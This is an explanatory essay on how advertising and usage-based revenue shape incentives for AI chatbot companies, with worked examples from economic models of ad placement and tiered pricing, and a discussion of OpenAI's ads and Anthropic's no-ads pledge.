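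Advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns now pay for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. This weakens the link between revenue and time spent but doesn't break it, just as paying by the click doesn't remove the incentive to keep people on a social media feed. OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent. It also says its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience have stayed strong as ads expanded, but it didn't publish those measures with the claim. It would be most useful for OpenAI to disclose whether it considers ad revenue or the number of answers when deciding which version of ChatGPT to release. The company plans to let businesses reach people "in more native ways," which could make ads harder to keep separate from answers.

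A company that sells subscriptions has its own reason to limit ads. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that decides, for each question, whether to show an ad with the answer. In this model, the chatbot should show an ad only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe.

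Suppose an ad would earn two cents if the user reads the answer, and 80% of users would. The ad is worth 1.6 cents on average. If an ad-free answer raises the user's chance of subscribing by one in 10,000, and a new subscriber is worth $200, then leaving out the ad is worth two cents. For a user whose chance rises by only half as much, leaving it out is worth one cent, and the company earns more by showing the ad. People who are unlikely to pay would therefore see the most advertising. In the model, competition makes ad-free answers more attractive to the company, because users annoyed by ads can switch to a competitor.

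The simulations also show a kind of path dependence. A company that starts with many ads earns more at first but loses users, and switching to ad-free answers later doesn't recover what it would have gained by offering them from the start. The lasting effect is on the number of users, not on what the company tries to increase. This effect is partly built into the model, in which people who leave never come back, although real users often do.

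### Anthropic's decision not to sell ads

Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that people tell an assistant private things and shouldn't have to wonder whether its advice has a commercial motive. It also argued that even ads placed outside the answers would give the company a reason to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, although the most useful conversation might be a short one.

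Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. Under it, Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit and not because they feel compelled. This is a training target of sorts, closer to users' wellbeing than to how much they use Claude. Because the constitution is a statement of intentions, it doesn't show how well Claude meets that target.

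The policy also suits Anthropic's business. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company's prospectus contains no plan for advertising, and ads would add very little revenue now. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned $3 a year from each, the total would be $300 million, less than 0.4% of an annualized $80 billion. Because Anthropic gives up so little by keeping its promise, doing so is weak evidence of how it would act if ads were worth a fifth of its revenue. But it has advertised the promise so widely that breaking it would now do the company more harm.

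Anthropic doesn't rely on ads, but it still has a reason to want more use, because 79% of its revenue grows when customers use more. Much of that use comes from software that works through a company's files or code. If such a program runs for an hour longer than necessary, it wastes the customer's money but takes up nobody's free time. The risk to wellbeing is greater in conversations with individuals, which bring in much less of Anthropic's revenue.

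### When advertising helps users

Refusing to sell ads has a cost for people who can't afford a subscription. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model this trade-off for a single company that chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each of its plans. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, which the model represents with a number *θ* between 0 and 1. A consumer's benefit from a plan is

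θ × q × (1 − δα) − price,

where *q* is the quality of the service, *α* is the intensity of advertising, from 0 to 1, and *δ* is the share of quality lost when advertising is at its maximum. Ads could reduce quality by making people trust the answers less, or by making them less willing to share the details that good advice requires. In a survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% of American users said ads would make them less willing to let an assistant personalize its answers.

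Without ads, the company in the model offers nothing useful to the half of consumers who value quality least, even though they would pay something, because a better cheap plan tempts people away from the expensive ones. Improving the plan meant for someone with valuation *θ* raises what that person will pay by *θ*. But the company must then cut its prices for everyone with a higher valuation, a share of 1 − *θ* if valuations are evenly spread. The net gain is *θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1, which is negative when *θ* is below one half.

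Advertising changes this calculation because ads earn more when the service is better. A capable model can identify what a user is looking for and help match it to an advertiser. Ad revenue may then justify serving people whose subscriptions alone would not. The table shows the calculation for one of the paper's cases, in which ads at full intensity reduce a plan's quality by 60%.

| Consumers, by how much they value quality | Without ads | With ads | Result |
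|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Nothing for most, a basic plan for the rest | A more capable plan with as many ads as possible | Better off |
| Next 18% | An ad-free plan | A less capable plan with some ads | Worse off |
| Top 15% | An ad-free plan | The same plan at a higher price | Worse off |

Ads hurt the top group even though its members never see them. The plans just below theirs have become worse, so these members have less reason to switch to a cheaper plan, and the company can charge them more. The person who values quality most pays 5% more for the same service. In this case the losses at the top outweigh the gains lower down, so consumers as a group are worse off with ads.

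Banning ads would also remove the money that pays for the lowest tier of service, so a ban isn't necessarily the best response. Ji and colleagues give an example in which consumers do best under a limit on advertising.

| Rule | Total benefit to consumers |
|---|---|
| No limit on ads | 0.032 |
| Ads at no more than 78% of full intensity | 0.049 |
| No ads at all | 0.042 |

A moderate limit makes the cheap plans more useful, so the company has to treat its premium customers better to keep them from switching. If the limit is too strict, ad revenue no longer covers good service, and the company cuts the quality of the cheap plans.

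The result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. In this example, ads at full intensity remove 90% of a plan's quality, and the company serves everyone when there is no limit. In the earlier case, where a quarter of consumers get nothing useful, adding a slight limit where there was none would make consumers worse off in total. Nobody has measured these quantities for ChatGPT, so the model can't be used to find the right limit for it. The model also assumes a monopoly, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers.

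The model's most important limitation for wellbeing is its assumption that people always benefit from what they choose. Quality includes the amount of use a plan allows, so a larger allowance can only help. The model doesn't let the company make its chatbot more flattering or harder to stop using, and no one talks to it for longer than they meant to. Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms includes that kind of design choice, which removes the user's entire benefit from an ad-supported service in their model.

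A small amount of wasted time could reverse the result for the people whom ads are supposed to help. In the case with four groups, the 42% who benefit gain an average of 0.0056 in the model's units. The most expensive subscription costs 0.79. If the ad-supported plan also led them to waste time worth just 1% of that price, their average gain would disappear.

US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. In the model, such a ban could help children only by improving the quality or price of their service. But the main argument for the ban is that children may choose things that are bad for them, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.
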